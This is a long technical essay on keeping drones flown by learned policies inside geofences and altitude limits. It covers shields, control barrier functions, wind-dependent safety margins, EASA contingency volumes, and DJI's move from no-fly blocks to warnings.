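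A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover because its wings need moving air to produce lift, so "hold position" means flying in a circle. The circle's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 71 metres, so the circle wouldn't fit in a corridor 100 metres wide. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents a filter that steers such aircraft away from fences and other aircraft in simulation. It leaves formal limits on the control inputs to future work, but a real aircraft's maximum bank angle limits how tightly it can turn at a given speed.

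The fallback also has to start early enough to keep the drone inside the fence. *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations* (2020) describes monitors, generated from LTL formulas, that trigger a recovery action when the system violates a rule. To enforce a fence this way, the designer would have to give the monitor a boundary inside the actual fence.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) demonstrated collision avoidance with two quadrotors by modifying each command so that a backup controller could still keep the drones safe afterwards. The drones may never use the backup controller, because its purpose is to show that a safe way out exists.

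### VeriDrone's verified height limiter

The VeriDrone project at the University of California, San Diego, produced an early example of a height limit enforced in real flight. Its researchers used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, instead of computing a shield from an automaton. In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues verified two modules, one that limits velocity and one that limits altitude, and ran both on a real quadcopter.

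In a test that UCSD (2015) describes, a human pilot flew aggressively to the right near the height limit, then held the throttle fully up while moving in other directions and spinning the drone. The limiter kept engaging, and the quadcopter stayed within its bounds. UCSD reports that the team later verified and flew other controllers, including a geofence. The limiter would treat a throttle command from a learned policy the same way as one from the pilot.

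VeriDrone also addresses a weakness of computed shields. A shield's table can be correct while the program that reads it has a bug, such as passing a height in feet when the table expects metres. *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, by Malecha and colleagues, describes the framework, which covers every level from the mathematical model to the C code on the drone. But people have to design the controller and guide the proof, whereas a synthesis program can compute a new shield when the rules change.

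### A quadrotor with a shield, a penalty or neither

Kochdumper and colleagues compared a shield with a penalty, using a simulated quadrotor that moves only up, down and sideways. The policy sets the rotor thrust and earns its reward by following a given path, part of which lies in a forbidden region.

Every 0.02 seconds, the shield computes all the states that the drone could reach in the next half second under each available thrust, allowing for a bounded disturbance. If the proposed thrust could take the drone into the forbidden region, the shield picks the closest one that could not. This took 0.004 seconds on average. The results for the three ways of training were:

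| Training | Steps until learning levelled off | Violations during training | Flight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety information | 400,000 | Yes | Entered the forbidden region, unless the shield was added |
| Penalty for violations | 2 million | Yes | Entered the forbidden region |
| With the shield | 400,000 | None | Stayed out, with the shield on |

Adding the shield after training prevented violations, but the policy trained with it flew more smoothly. A different penalty might have done better. The task was unusually hard for penalties because it rewarded the drone for entering the forbidden region, but a delivery drone whose shortest route crosses a no-fly zone faces a similar conflict.

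The half-second horizon would be a serious limitation for a faster drone. The drone in the earlier braking example needs three seconds to stop, so a shield that checks only the next half second could approve a thrust that makes a breach unavoidable. Kochdumper and colleagues propose adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end with the vehicle stopped in a safe place.

They also tested a three-dimensional quadrotor in simulated tunnels full of obstacles, using an existing policy that outputs velocities. The shield intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%) and changed the velocity by 1.13 metres per second on average. A shield that intervenes this often influences the flight about as much as the policy does, so an operator would probably do better to retrain the policy.

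### The barrier condition for a flat fence

For commands that change hundreds of times a second, a continuous safety filter is usually a better choice than an automaton. It works with the drone's measured position and speed instead of cells, so it doesn't need a grid. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in the safe region and zero on its edge. In a beginner's tutorial, dev10110, in *Control Barrier Functions*, uses a flat wall at position x_max:

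h = x_max − x

The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. For a drone that follows velocity commands exactly, dh/dt is −v, where v is the speed towards the fence, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(x_max − x)

The permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so the drone slows down smoothly and never crosses the fence.

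The drone's braking limits how large the constant α can be, because following the limit exactly requires a deceleration of αv. A drone that flies at up to 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs α to be at most 1/3 per second. At that value, the filter starts to slow a drone flying at full speed 45 metres from the fence, twice its stopping distance of 22.5 metres. A barrier based on v²/(2a) would let the drone come closer at full speed, but the drone would then have to brake as hard as it can all the way to the fence.

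If the policy commands acceleration, usually by tilting the drone, the command doesn't appear in dh/dt at all. The designer then applies the same condition a second time, to the quantity α₁(x_max − x) − v, which must also stay positive. This gives a limit on the acceleration u towards the fence:

u ≤ α₁α₂(x_max − x) − (α₁ + α₂)v

With α₁ = 1/3 and α₂ = 3, a drone at 15 metres per second can hold its speed until it is 50 metres from the fence. At 45 metres, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared.

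When several limits apply at once, an optimisation program finds the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies all of them. *Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025) reports a test of this kind of filter on a real quadrotor, which ran all the calculations on board 750 times a second. The drone followed a side-to-side path 2 metres wide at up to about 1.3 metres per second. When the path crossed a virtual fence, the filter kept the drone on the safe side.

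Kochdumper and colleagues note that a suitable barrier function for these filters can be hard to find and often excludes many safe states, and that measurement errors and limits on the controls are difficult to include. A flat fence is about the easiest case for these filters to handle.

### Racing drones at 104 kilometres per hour

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) built a filter for much higher speeds. Their drone had to stay inside a virtual box while a human pilot tried to fly it out. The filter sits between the pilot's radio commands and the flight controller, and it can change the throttle and rotation rates. It runs 400 times a second on a 10-gram microcontroller, while the flight controller tracks the rotation rates 8,000 times a second.

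Instead of solving an optimisation problem, the microcontroller simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over immediately and stopped the drone. The smallest value of h along that simulated path, h_min, measures how safe the current state is. The filter then mixes the two commands:

command = λ × pilot + (1 − λ) × backup

λ = 1 − exp(−βh_min/v)

Here β is a tuning constant and v is the speed towards the boundary. Far from the boundary, λ is close to 1, so the pilot has almost full control. λ falls to 0 when the backup controller can only just keep the drone inside. The backup controller also moves the drone slightly away from the boundary, because otherwise λ would stay near 0 and the pilot would be stuck there.

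In an outdoor test, the drone flew at a barrier at 104 kilometres per hour, began to brake 15 metres away and came no closer than 1.7 metres. Its deceleration averaged about 31 metres per second squared, more than three times gravity, which required it to tilt to nearly 90 degrees. A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared would need over 80 metres to stop from that speed. In a second test, the pilot sent no commands, as if the radio had failed, and the drone fell from 70 metres. It reached 60 kilometres per hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. Singletary and colleagues also plotted four flights in which the drone approached a barrier two to four times per flight and never left the box.

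The filter only needs throttle and rotation rates, so it would accept commands from a learned policy just as well. But the tests used a fixed box, so they don't cover zones that open and close or rules that depend on the drone's history. Mixing the commands also slows the drone when it flies along a wall, not just towards it, which would be a nuisance for a drone inspecting buildings beside a fence.

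### Switching or making the smallest correction

Filters differ in how much control they take from the policy. A Simplex filter switches completely to a safe controller when the drone gets too close to a boundary. An optimisation-based filter, such as an active set invariance filter (ASIF), makes only the smallest correction needed. *Ensuring Quadrotor Safety Through Geofencing with Run Time Assurance* (De la Barcena, 2023), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Houston, compared the two on simulated quadcopters inside a virtual cube, with separate barrier functions for each axis.

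A switch to a braking controller, like a fixed hovering action, would stop even a drone's harmless motion along a fence, which an optimisation-based filter could leave alone. Switching is easier to implement and check, because the program only has to decide when to change controllers. But a drone close to the threshold may switch back and forth repeatedly, and the policy loses all control each time the braking controller takes over. The optimisation-based filter avoids these jumps but has to solve an optimisation problem on time at every step, and the problem may have no solution if the limits conflict.

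The same laboratory has since moved to real drones. Fickman reports in *New Autonomous Monitor Prevents Drone Crashes in Real Time* that Marzia Cescon's group at Houston built an onboard "safety supervisor" from control barrier functions. It monitors the drone's tilt and position and pushes the drone away from the fence when it predicts a dangerous approach. The group combined it with standard controllers, not learned policies.

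### An automaton above a continuous filter

An automaton can keep track of approvals, deadlines and where a drone has been, and a continuous filter can account for the drone's momentum. The two can be combined so that the automaton decides which region is permitted and the filter keeps the drone inside it. Whenever the drone's region, an approval or the clock changes, the automaton updates its state, looks up the region permitted in that state and sends the positions of that region's walls to the filter. The filter then checks every command from the policy against those walls until the next update.

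For a corridor with a single entrance, the first region might be a box that includes the gate but not the corridor. Once the drone is in the gate, the automaton can switch to a second box that contains both the gate and the corridor, provided the drone can stop inside that box. If the drone is 6 metres from the line of the corridor's side wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the automaton has to keep the first box until the drone has slowed enough to stop within the second.

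This division makes the automaton's model much smaller. Because the filter can hold the drone inside any permitted region, the model no longer needs to track speeds or 10-metre cells. A map with 40 regions and rules that need 20 automaton states would have at most 800 combinations. The guarantee then depends on the filter, since the automaton's plan fails if the filter can't keep the drone inside its region.

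Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, tested a related arrangement in simulation. A planner works out the order in which a robot must visit several moving targets, and a filter corrects the learned policy's velocity so that the robot arrives on time. In its simplest form, their barrier function is

b = time left − distance/(top speed − strongest disturbance)

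The filter keeps b from falling below zero. The same formula would also work for an approval that is about to expire. With a top speed of 15 metres per second and a headwind of up to 3 metres per second, a drone at the southern edge of the border strip needs about 154 seconds to get out. The filter would therefore have to send it north at least 154 seconds before the approval ends.

The robot kept to its schedule in 99.56% of cases when it had to visit a charger regularly, and in 95.2% when it also had to visit two other moving targets. Most failures were late arrivals, which happened because the filter relaxes its condition when the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy it. Reaching a charger a little late is usually acceptable, but a drone that leaves the strip late has broken the rule. For an airspace limit, the automaton should therefore block entry unless the drone has enough time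 to get out.

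## Setting safety margins near boundaries in wind

A gust can push a drone across a boundary even when the policy and the shield both choose sensible actions. Every shield therefore needs a disturbance bound, the largest push from wind and model error that its guarantee covers. This bound largely determines the margin, the distance from a boundary at which the shield begins to restrict actions. The bound must be large enough for the guarantee to hold on windy days, but if it is too large, the margins can fill the whole permitted volume and leave the drone no room to fly.

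### Position error, delay and braking distance

For a drone that can hover, a simple horizontal margin has three parts:

margin = e + vτ + v²/(2a)

Here e is the position error, v is the speed over the ground towards the boundary, τ is the delay before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. The table assumes an error of 3 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, for a drone that flies at 10 metres per second through the air:

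| Wind | Speed towards the fence | Error | Delay | Braking | Margin | In 10 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s headwind | 5 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 m | 3.1 m | 7.6 m | 10 m |
| Calm | 10 m/s | 3 m | 3 m | 12.5 m | 18.5 m | 20 m |
| 5 m/s tailwind | 15 m/s | 3 m | 4.5 m | 28.1 m | 35.6 m | 40 m |

The tailwind raises the speed by half but nearly doubles the margin, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An autopilot that controls ground speed would hold 10 metres per second in a steady tailwind, although a sudden gust could still briefly carry the drone faster. If the policy commands tilt instead, the autopilot does not correct for the tailwind. The margin calculation must also use a deceleration that the drone can achieve in that wind. ASSURE (2021), a US university research alliance, found that wind shear and turbulence in cities significantly reduce a drone's manoeuvrability,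 so a deceleration measured over an open field may be too high for flight between buildings.

In a corridor 60 metres wide, a margin of 20 metres on each side leaves a strip 20 metres wide in the middle. Margins of 40 metres overlap, so the drone has nowhere to fly.

A crosswind blows towards only one wall, so the designer can recover some of this space by using a smaller margin at the other. Stevens and Atkins similarly give geofences a uniform buffer on every side and an extra one in the direction of a steady wind. In the corridor, the downwind wall would need 40 metres and the upwind wall only 10, leaving 10 metres between the margins. With cells 2 metres wide, the margins would be 36 and 8 metres, leaving 16 metres. But if the wind can change direction during the flight, both walls need the larger margin again.

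Limiting the speed towards the walls works better, since a drone flying along a corridor has little reason to approach them at 10 metres per second. At 3 metres per second over the ground, the margin is only about 5 metres. A shield whose model includes speed makes this adjustment automatically, provided the autopilot can hold the speed limit in the crosswind.

Fixed-wing aircraft have to turn back instead of stopping. Stevens and Atkins calculate how far such an aircraft travels towards the fence while it turns with the wind behind it:

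distance = (V/ω)√(1 − W²/V²) + (W/ω) arccos(−W/V)

V is the airspeed, W is the wind speed, which must be lower than V, and ω is the turn rate in radians per second. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the earlier turning radius of 71 metres grows to 101 metres with a tailwind of 5 metres per second and to 135 metres with one of 10. If the fallback action is to circle, the wind also stretches the circle. *Safe Periodic Trochoidal Paths for Fixed-Wing UAVs in Confined Windy Environments* (2025) calculates the smallest region that can contain a repeating path whatever the wind direction, and tests the effect on three maps of mountainous terrain. It also considers a cautious rule of planning with twice the minimum turning radius.

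### The 120-metre ceiling in rising air

Wind can also lift a drone through its ceiling. In the earlier example of a 120-metre ceiling, the shield acts once a second, and each action changes the vertical speed v by at most 2 metres per second, within a range of −4 to 4. Suppose rising air adds 0 to 2 metres to the drone's height at every step. The shield must allow for the full 2 metres each time.

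In the first round of the calculation, braking as hard as possible at v = 4 slows the drone to v = 2 while it rises by up to 4 metres, so the program removes every state with v = 4 above 116 metres. At v = 2, the drone can stop climbing but may still drift up by 2 metres, so the program removes every state with v = 2 above 118 metres.

In calm air the calculation ended after one round of removals, but in wind it takes a second. A drone at 116 metres with v = 4 could end up at 120 metres with v = 2, a state that the first round removed. The limit for v = 4 therefore falls to 114 metres, and no further states are removed. The greatest safe heights are 114 metres at v = 4 (down from 118 in calm air), 118 metres at v = 2, and 120 metres when the drone is level or descending.

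The shield allows the drone to choose its next vertical speed at these heights:

| Next vertical speed | Calm air | Rising air, up to 2 m per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 114 m or lower | 108 m or lower |
| 2 m/s | 118 m or lower | 114 m or lower |
| 0 m/s | 120 m or lower | 118 m or lower |
| −2 or −4 m/s | 120 m or lower | 120 m or lower |

An upward drift of 2 metres per step lowers the altitude limit for a full-speed climb by 6 metres, because the air can lift the drone for three steps before the drone starts to descend. From 108 metres, the drone could rise to 114, then 118, then 120.

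If the drift can reach 6 metres per step, no safe state remains. The drone can descend at most 4 metres per second, so the air can lift it by 2 metres per step even at full descent. A drone that starts at 20 metres would pass the ceiling after 51 seconds. A rising current that strong and that long is very unlikely, but the safety game assumes the worst value at every step.

The designer can make the model more realistic by assuming a limit on how often strong gusts occur. Suppose the drift reaches 6 metres in at most one of any five consecutive steps and stays within 2 metres otherwise. The drone can then recover between gusts, and a shield exists. When a strong gust is possible, the greatest safe heights are 110 metres at v = 4, 114 metres at v = 2, 116 metres in level flight and 118 metres when descending. The model has to track how long ago the last strong gust came, so it needs five copies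 of each state. The guarantee also depends on the assumed gap between strong gusts, and it no longer holds if two occur within five consecutive steps.

### Repeated switching at the margin

Even a correct shield can make a drone fly badly near its limit. Suppose the policy tries to hover at 118 metres in rising air. The shield allows this, and the air lifts the drone to 120 metres. The shield then forces a descent at 2 metres per second, and if the air is still for a moment, the drone sinks back to 118 metres. The policy stops the descent, the air lifts the drone again, and the cycle repeats. The drone never breaks the rule, but it wastes energy and would take poor photographs.

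Errors in the position estimate can have the same effect without any wind. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), which presents a system for monitoring aircraft, describes a reconnaissance flight whose recorded path briefly crosses the geofence several times. Position errors are one possible reason, so some of those crossings may never have happened. A monitor that reacted to each one would have started and cancelled its response repeatedly.

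The usual fix is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start an intervention and another, further from the boundary, to end it. In the ceiling example, a shield that has forced a descent could continue it until the drone is at 114 metres. Starting from level flight at 120 metres, this takes four seconds in the strongest modelled updraft. Continuing the descent is safe because the shield always allows descents in that range. Hysteresis needs only one extra bit of memory, to record whether a descent is in progress. If the position estimate can be off by up to 3 metres either way, the two thresholds should be more than 6 metres apart, because the estimate can change by 6 metres while the drone stays still.

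*DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, adds a time limit. If wind carries the drone over its fence or too close to it, the drone tries to reach a target inside the margin within 5 seconds. If it succeeds, it continues the mission. Otherwise, it lands and reports its location. The time limit prevents a drone that cannot make progress against the wind from staying at the boundary until its battery runs out.

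Another solution is to restrict the drone gradually. *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, a NASA paper, describes a mechanism that limits how fast a drone may approach the fence, much as a barrier function does. Stevens and Atkins place a warning boundary inside the one where the safety controller takes over, so the normal guidance system has a chance to turn the drone away first. A learned policy could receive the same warning as part of its observations.

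A designer can also limit how quickly commands change, but this slows the response. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses a learned policy to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. After a change in the target airspeed, the policy settled in about 2.3 seconds by itself and in 4.7 seconds with a filter that limited throttle changes to reduce oscillation. At 10 metres per second, each extra second of delay near a fence adds 10 metres to the margin. It would be better to let the shield brake at once and limit command changes only when it hands control back to the policy.

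### A learned switch in random wind

A one-way switch cannot oscillate, but it ends the mission each time it acts, so a false alarm ends a mission needlessly. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied such a switch on a simulated six-rotor drone flying a fixed route inside a box-shaped geofence. The switch turned off the rotors and deployed a parachute. Each flight had a different random wind field, and without the switch, the wind pushed the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights.

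The baseline deployed the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the fence. The alternative was a learned switch that deployed it based on the drone's speed and distance from the fence along each of three axes, and the two horizontal components of the wind. The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the switch used only these eight and a record of whether the parachute was already out. It added them up with learned weights, which made it far easier for an engineer to inspect than a neural network.

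The learner lost 1 point for leaving the fence and a smaller amount, α, for deploying the parachute. If α is 0.2, deployment is worthwhile when the chance of leaving exceeds roughly 20%. Lazarus and colleagues varied α for the learned switch and the distance for the baseline, then plotted the chance of deployment against the chance of staying inside for each. The learned switch consistently did better.

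The learned switch was hard to train because reinforcement learning usually tries random actions, and a single random parachute deployment ends the useful part of a flight. With even a 1% chance of deployment at each step, the parachute would deploy in more than 99% of 500-step flights. The first learned switches deployed it in every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training with flights controlled by the fixed-distance switch.

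The baseline was quite weak, however, because it ignored the wind and treated a drone flying along the fence the same as one flying straight at it. The margin formula above corrects both faults without learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using speed and wind, but it doesn't show that a learned switch would beat a well-designed formula. It also covered only one route.

A learned switch of this kind has no worst-case guarantee, since it allows some risk in exchange for fewer deployments. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) add a safety condition to learning by changing the rewards so that an optimal switching policy is safe in the model if its total reward is zero or more. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller flew for significantly more of the time than with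 existing switches.

A drone can still drift outside its geofence after deploying a parachute. If it descends at 5 metres per second from 60 metres up, it takes 12 seconds to land, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry it 60 metres sideways. The simulation by Lazarus and colleagues did not reproduce this drift because its parachute affected only vertical motion.

### Contingency volumes and ground-risk buffers in Europe

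European risk assessments leave space for both braking and falling. Operators in the EU's specific category usually use a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment), which EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out. EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency. The method divides the space into three parts:

- The flight geography is the volume in which the drone flies normally.
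- The contingency volume surrounds it and gives the drone room to return or land safely after something has gone wrong.
- The ground-risk buffer is an area on the ground around both, where a drone that has left the contingency volume should come down.

EASA works through an example for a multirotor 1.5 metres across that flies at up to 10 metres per second in winds of up to 3 metres per second. The flight geography is 100 metres high. The contingency volume extends 34.5 metres to each side and up to a height of 113.1 metres, and the ground-risk buffer adds 113.8 metres beyond that. EASA's simplest rule, the 1-to-1 principle, makes this buffer about as wide as the drone's height above the ground. If everything must fit over a controlled field 400 metres square, the flight geography can be only about 103 metres square.

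The horizontal contingency width has nearly the same form as the margin formula. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds the satellite, position-holding and map errors to the reaction and braking distances. It calculates braking distance as v²/(2g tan φ), where φ is the maximum tilt. With the errors in EASA's example (0.5, 3 and 1 metres), a reaction time of one second and a tilt of 45 degrees, the width is 19.6 metres. EASA's printed figure of 34.5 metres is well above what its listed inputs seem to give, so an operator should redo the calculation instead of copying the result.

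A shield could reduce this width because it reacts faster than a person. EASA's one-second reaction time is for a pilot who starts the manoeuvre by hand, and it adds 10 metres at this speed. A delay of 0.3 seconds would add 3 metres.

The German formula includes wind only in the ground-risk buffer. If the operator enters the drone's airspeed as its maximum speed, the contingency width omits the effect of a tailwind. In EASA's example, a 3-metre-per-second tailwind would raise the speed to 13 metres per second and the calculated width from 19.6 to 26.1 metres.

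The shield should normally enforce the edge of the flight geography, with its own margin inside that edge, because EASA treats every entry into the contingency volume as an abnormal situation. A shield that regularly used this volume to brake would turn ordinary flights into abnormal ones. Enforcing the inner edge reserves the contingency volume for failures that the shield cannot handle, such as a broken motor, but the drone loses space to both the contingency volume and the shield's margin.

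### Geofences that vary with the wind

Buffers sized for the strongest permitted wind waste space on calm days. *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, by D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues at NASA and its contractors, investigated whether each flight's buffer could depend on the drone and the weather. A NASA traffic management prototype had used a buffer of 30 metres horizontally and vertically for every flight.

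Their simpler method calculates how far the wind could carry a drone off its planned path in one second, which they assumed was long enough for it to recover. For ten types of multirotor at two test sites, it gave horizontal buffers of 11.6 to 13.7 metres and vertical buffers of 4 to 9.1 metres. Speed made little difference. At one site, a drone with a top speed of 24.6 metres per second needed less than 2 metres more horizontally than one with a top speed of 8.9.

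Their other method simulated a small quadrotor and its controller flying past a building. The drone stayed within 5 metres of its path, but in a strong side wind it arrived almost 120 seconds late. When the researchers stopped assuming small tilt angles, the delay fell to about 2 seconds. A modelling error that barely moved the drone off its path could therefore have made it overrun a time-limited approval by about two minutes.

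These buffers are too small to use directly as a shield's margin because they surround a path that the drone is trying to follow, whereas a learned policy might fly straight at the fence. At 10 metres per second, the earlier formula requires a margin of 18.5 metres. The simpler method also averages the buffers calculated at different points on the weather map, so the windiest point could need a larger buffer than the average. In an abstract in NASA's archive that is more cautious than the paper's own summary, D'Souza, Ishihara and Nikaido write that the first model was not accurate enough for efficient scheduling and that the second failed to capture the drone's behaviour over a significant part of the wind range.

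The available wind data were also coarse. The US forecast that D'Souza and colleagues used gives wind at 10 and 80 metres above the ground on a 3-kilometre grid, with no vertical component. They estimated vertical wind from its average share of the total wind in measurements at one of the sites. The disturbance bound in the ceiling example depends entirely on vertical wind, so a designer would need local measurements or a very cautious assumption.

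Researchers are still working on variable buffers. NASA's *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty* (2025) simulates delivery drones with different reserved volume sizes and levels of wind uncertainty to study the tradeoff between safety and efficiency. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) bases reserved volumes on the drone's own predicted path and compares them with standard volumes in simulation.

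### A quadrotor that learns its disturbances in a narrowing canyon

A drone can also estimate the disturbance from its own motion. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested this on a real Crazyflie, a tiny quadrotor, in a laboratory model of a canyon that narrowed along the route. The disturbance came mainly from the drone's own airflow, which bounced off the walls and the ground and grew stronger towards the narrow end. The test did not include outdoor wind.

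At each step, the system compares the drone's measured state with the state a simple model predicted, and treats the difference as the disturbance. A regression model uses the recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps. The disturbance bounds are the predicted mean plus and minus three standard deviations.

The shield is a continuous safety filter based on reachable sets, not an automaton. It calculates every state the drone could reach under the proposed command and any disturbance within the bounds. It accepts the command only if this set stays clear of the walls and the drone could return to its current state from anywhere in the set. Otherwise a conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator, takes over for that step, and the policy gets no training update.

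The drone advanced slowly inside the canyon because its target moved only 5 centimetres at a time. Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with learned bounds and five with fixed bounds set to an assumed worst case. They divided the area into cells 2 centimetres wide and calculated the share of commands that the shield classified as safe in each visited cell. Near the narrow end, this share averaged 24.99% across cells with fixed bounds and 63.1% with learned bounds. In the flight they plotted in detail, the fixed bounds led to long runs of fallback commands, while the interventions under learned bounds were brief and scattered.

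This is good evidence that fixed bounds can block a policy much more often than learned ones in a tight space. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the percentages measure how many commands each version accepted, and a version with looser bounds will accept more whether or not those bounds are correct. The paper gives no count of contacts with the walls.

Two features of the experiment also made the task easier than outdoor flight. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity, so the margin needed almost no allowance for position error. The policy was also trained to imitate the fallback controller rather than maximize a reward, so training did not encourage it to fly close to the walls. A policy rewarded for speed might propose many more unsafe commands.

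The guarantee is weaker than it would be with a true worst-case bound. If the disturbance followed a normal distribution and the predictions were perfect, about 0.27% of values would fall outside three standard deviations. At 50 steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds along each axis, assuming the steps are independent. Most would be harmless because the drone is rarely at the edge of its safe set, but they are too frequent to ignore. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also state that the method doesn't natively cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. Their recovery test checks that some sequence of commands could bring the drone back, but not that the fallback controller would choose that sequence.

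### Choosing between fixed and learned bounds

With a fixed bound, the operator can state the conditions of the guarantee before take-off. For example, the operations manual can forbid flights when the wind exceeds 5 metres per second, and the shield can assume gusts somewhat above that. Learned bounds let the drone use more of its airspace, but they depend on the next few seconds resembling the recent past. That assumption is least reliable when a drone flies out from behind a building into open wind.

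Conformal prediction is a more careful way to learn a bound. A program collects prediction errors from flights that it did not use to build its model and sets the bound at, for example, the value that 99% of them stay below. Unlike the three-standard-deviation rule, this doesn't assume a normal distribution. It does assume that future flights resemble the recorded ones, so errors collected on calm days are a poor guide to errors in a storm. Designers can enlarge the bound to allow for moderate changes in conditions. A bound meant to hold 99.9% of the time needs at least 999 recorded errors.

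Beirami and Islam used this method in a shield for their simulated F-16, with a bound meant to cover 70% of one-step errors. Their hardest test combined an altered aircraft model with noise, delays and a sudden change of target. The policy met its airspeed requirement in 60% of 20 runs without a shield, 75% with the simple filter that limited throttle changes, and 95% with the conformal shield. These results are encouraging, but one failure in 20 would be far too many for an airspace limit.

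A bound that changes during flight can also make the drone's current state unsafe. In calm air, the ceiling shield allows a drone to be at 118 metres with v = 4. If the air then starts to rise by 2 metres per step, the limit drops to 114 metres and that state is no longer safe. A shield that switches bounds only after measuring the stronger wind switches too late. The designer could compute a table for each wind level before take-off and assume a maximum rate at which the wind can strengthen, so that the drone starts to adapt in time. But that rate is itself a fixed bound that somebody has to justify.

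A fixed and a learned bound could work together at different boundaries. Enforcing both at the same boundary would gain nothing, since the drone could take only the actions that both allow. In a European flight area, the learned bound could apply at the edge of the flight geography and the fixed one at the outer edge of the contingency volume. For a drone that reaches 13 metres per second with the wind behind it, the earlier formula gives a fixed margin of 28 metres, which fits inside EASA's 34.5-metre contingency volume, so the fixed shield would not restrict normal flight. If the learned bound failed, the drone would enter the contingency volume, which the operator would have to treat as an abnormal event, but the fixed shield could still stop it before the outer edge.

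## Comparing shields with manufacturer geofences and traffic management

A shield is rarely the only system that responds to airspace limits. The manufacturer may have built in a map of no-fly zones, the autopilot usually has its own fence, and a traffic service may have approved the route before take-off. These layers can back up a shield, but they can also interfere with it. For example, an autopilot fence that takes control 40 metres from a boundary will override a shield before it starts braking at 25 metres. An operator therefore needs to know when each layer acts, who can override it and where its map comes from.

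### DJI's geofence and the change to warnings

DJI introduced no-fly zones for its drones in 2013. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that the drone compared its satellite-derived position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot through an app, and would not take off in those areas or fly into them.

The map grew after a government employee crashed a drone, believed to be a DJI Phantom, at the White House in January 2015. DJI responded with an update that covered Washington and more than 10,000 airports, but most owners could choose not to install it, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). In November 2015 DJI announced an update that would add temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let people with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves by giving a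 phone number and a credit card.

DJI later replaced the blocks with warnings, one region at a time. The change began in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024 and reached the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). The American update replaced DJI's own map with FAA data and turned no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but the drone keeps flying. On 17 November 2025 DJI began extending the change to all its remaining markets, and it planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

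DJI defended the change mainly by arguing that regulators hold operators responsible for their flights and had not made geofencing compulsory. It also argued that the old zones delayed legitimate work. A pilot could get FAA approval through LAANC almost instantly but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate unlocking request by hand, even for a rescue. DJI had also drawn its airport zones from an international template that did not always match the FAA's airspace.

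Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him and questions DJI's argument that Remote ID now helps the authorities enforce the rules, noting that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams.

A former member of a counter-drone team took a more mixed view in Commercial UAV News. The writer noted that pilots could always get past the zones with an unlocking code or a hack, but that many of those the team detected seemed not to know they were in restricted airspace. Police had time to reach these pilots while they switched their drones off and on to find out why the motors wouldn't start. The writer expected more incursions without the blocks.

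DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but neither its article nor Engadget's gives incident counts, so it is unclear how much safety the blocks added. The counter-drone account suggests they worked best on pilots who didn't know the rules. A learned policy likewise has no information about airspace law unless somebody supplies it. A block would stop such a policy, but an app warning would have no effect unless an engineer connected it to the drone's controls.

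### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, where the FAA had already banned drones. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The impact left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing and put the aircraft out of service. A judge sentenced the pilot to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, 2025).

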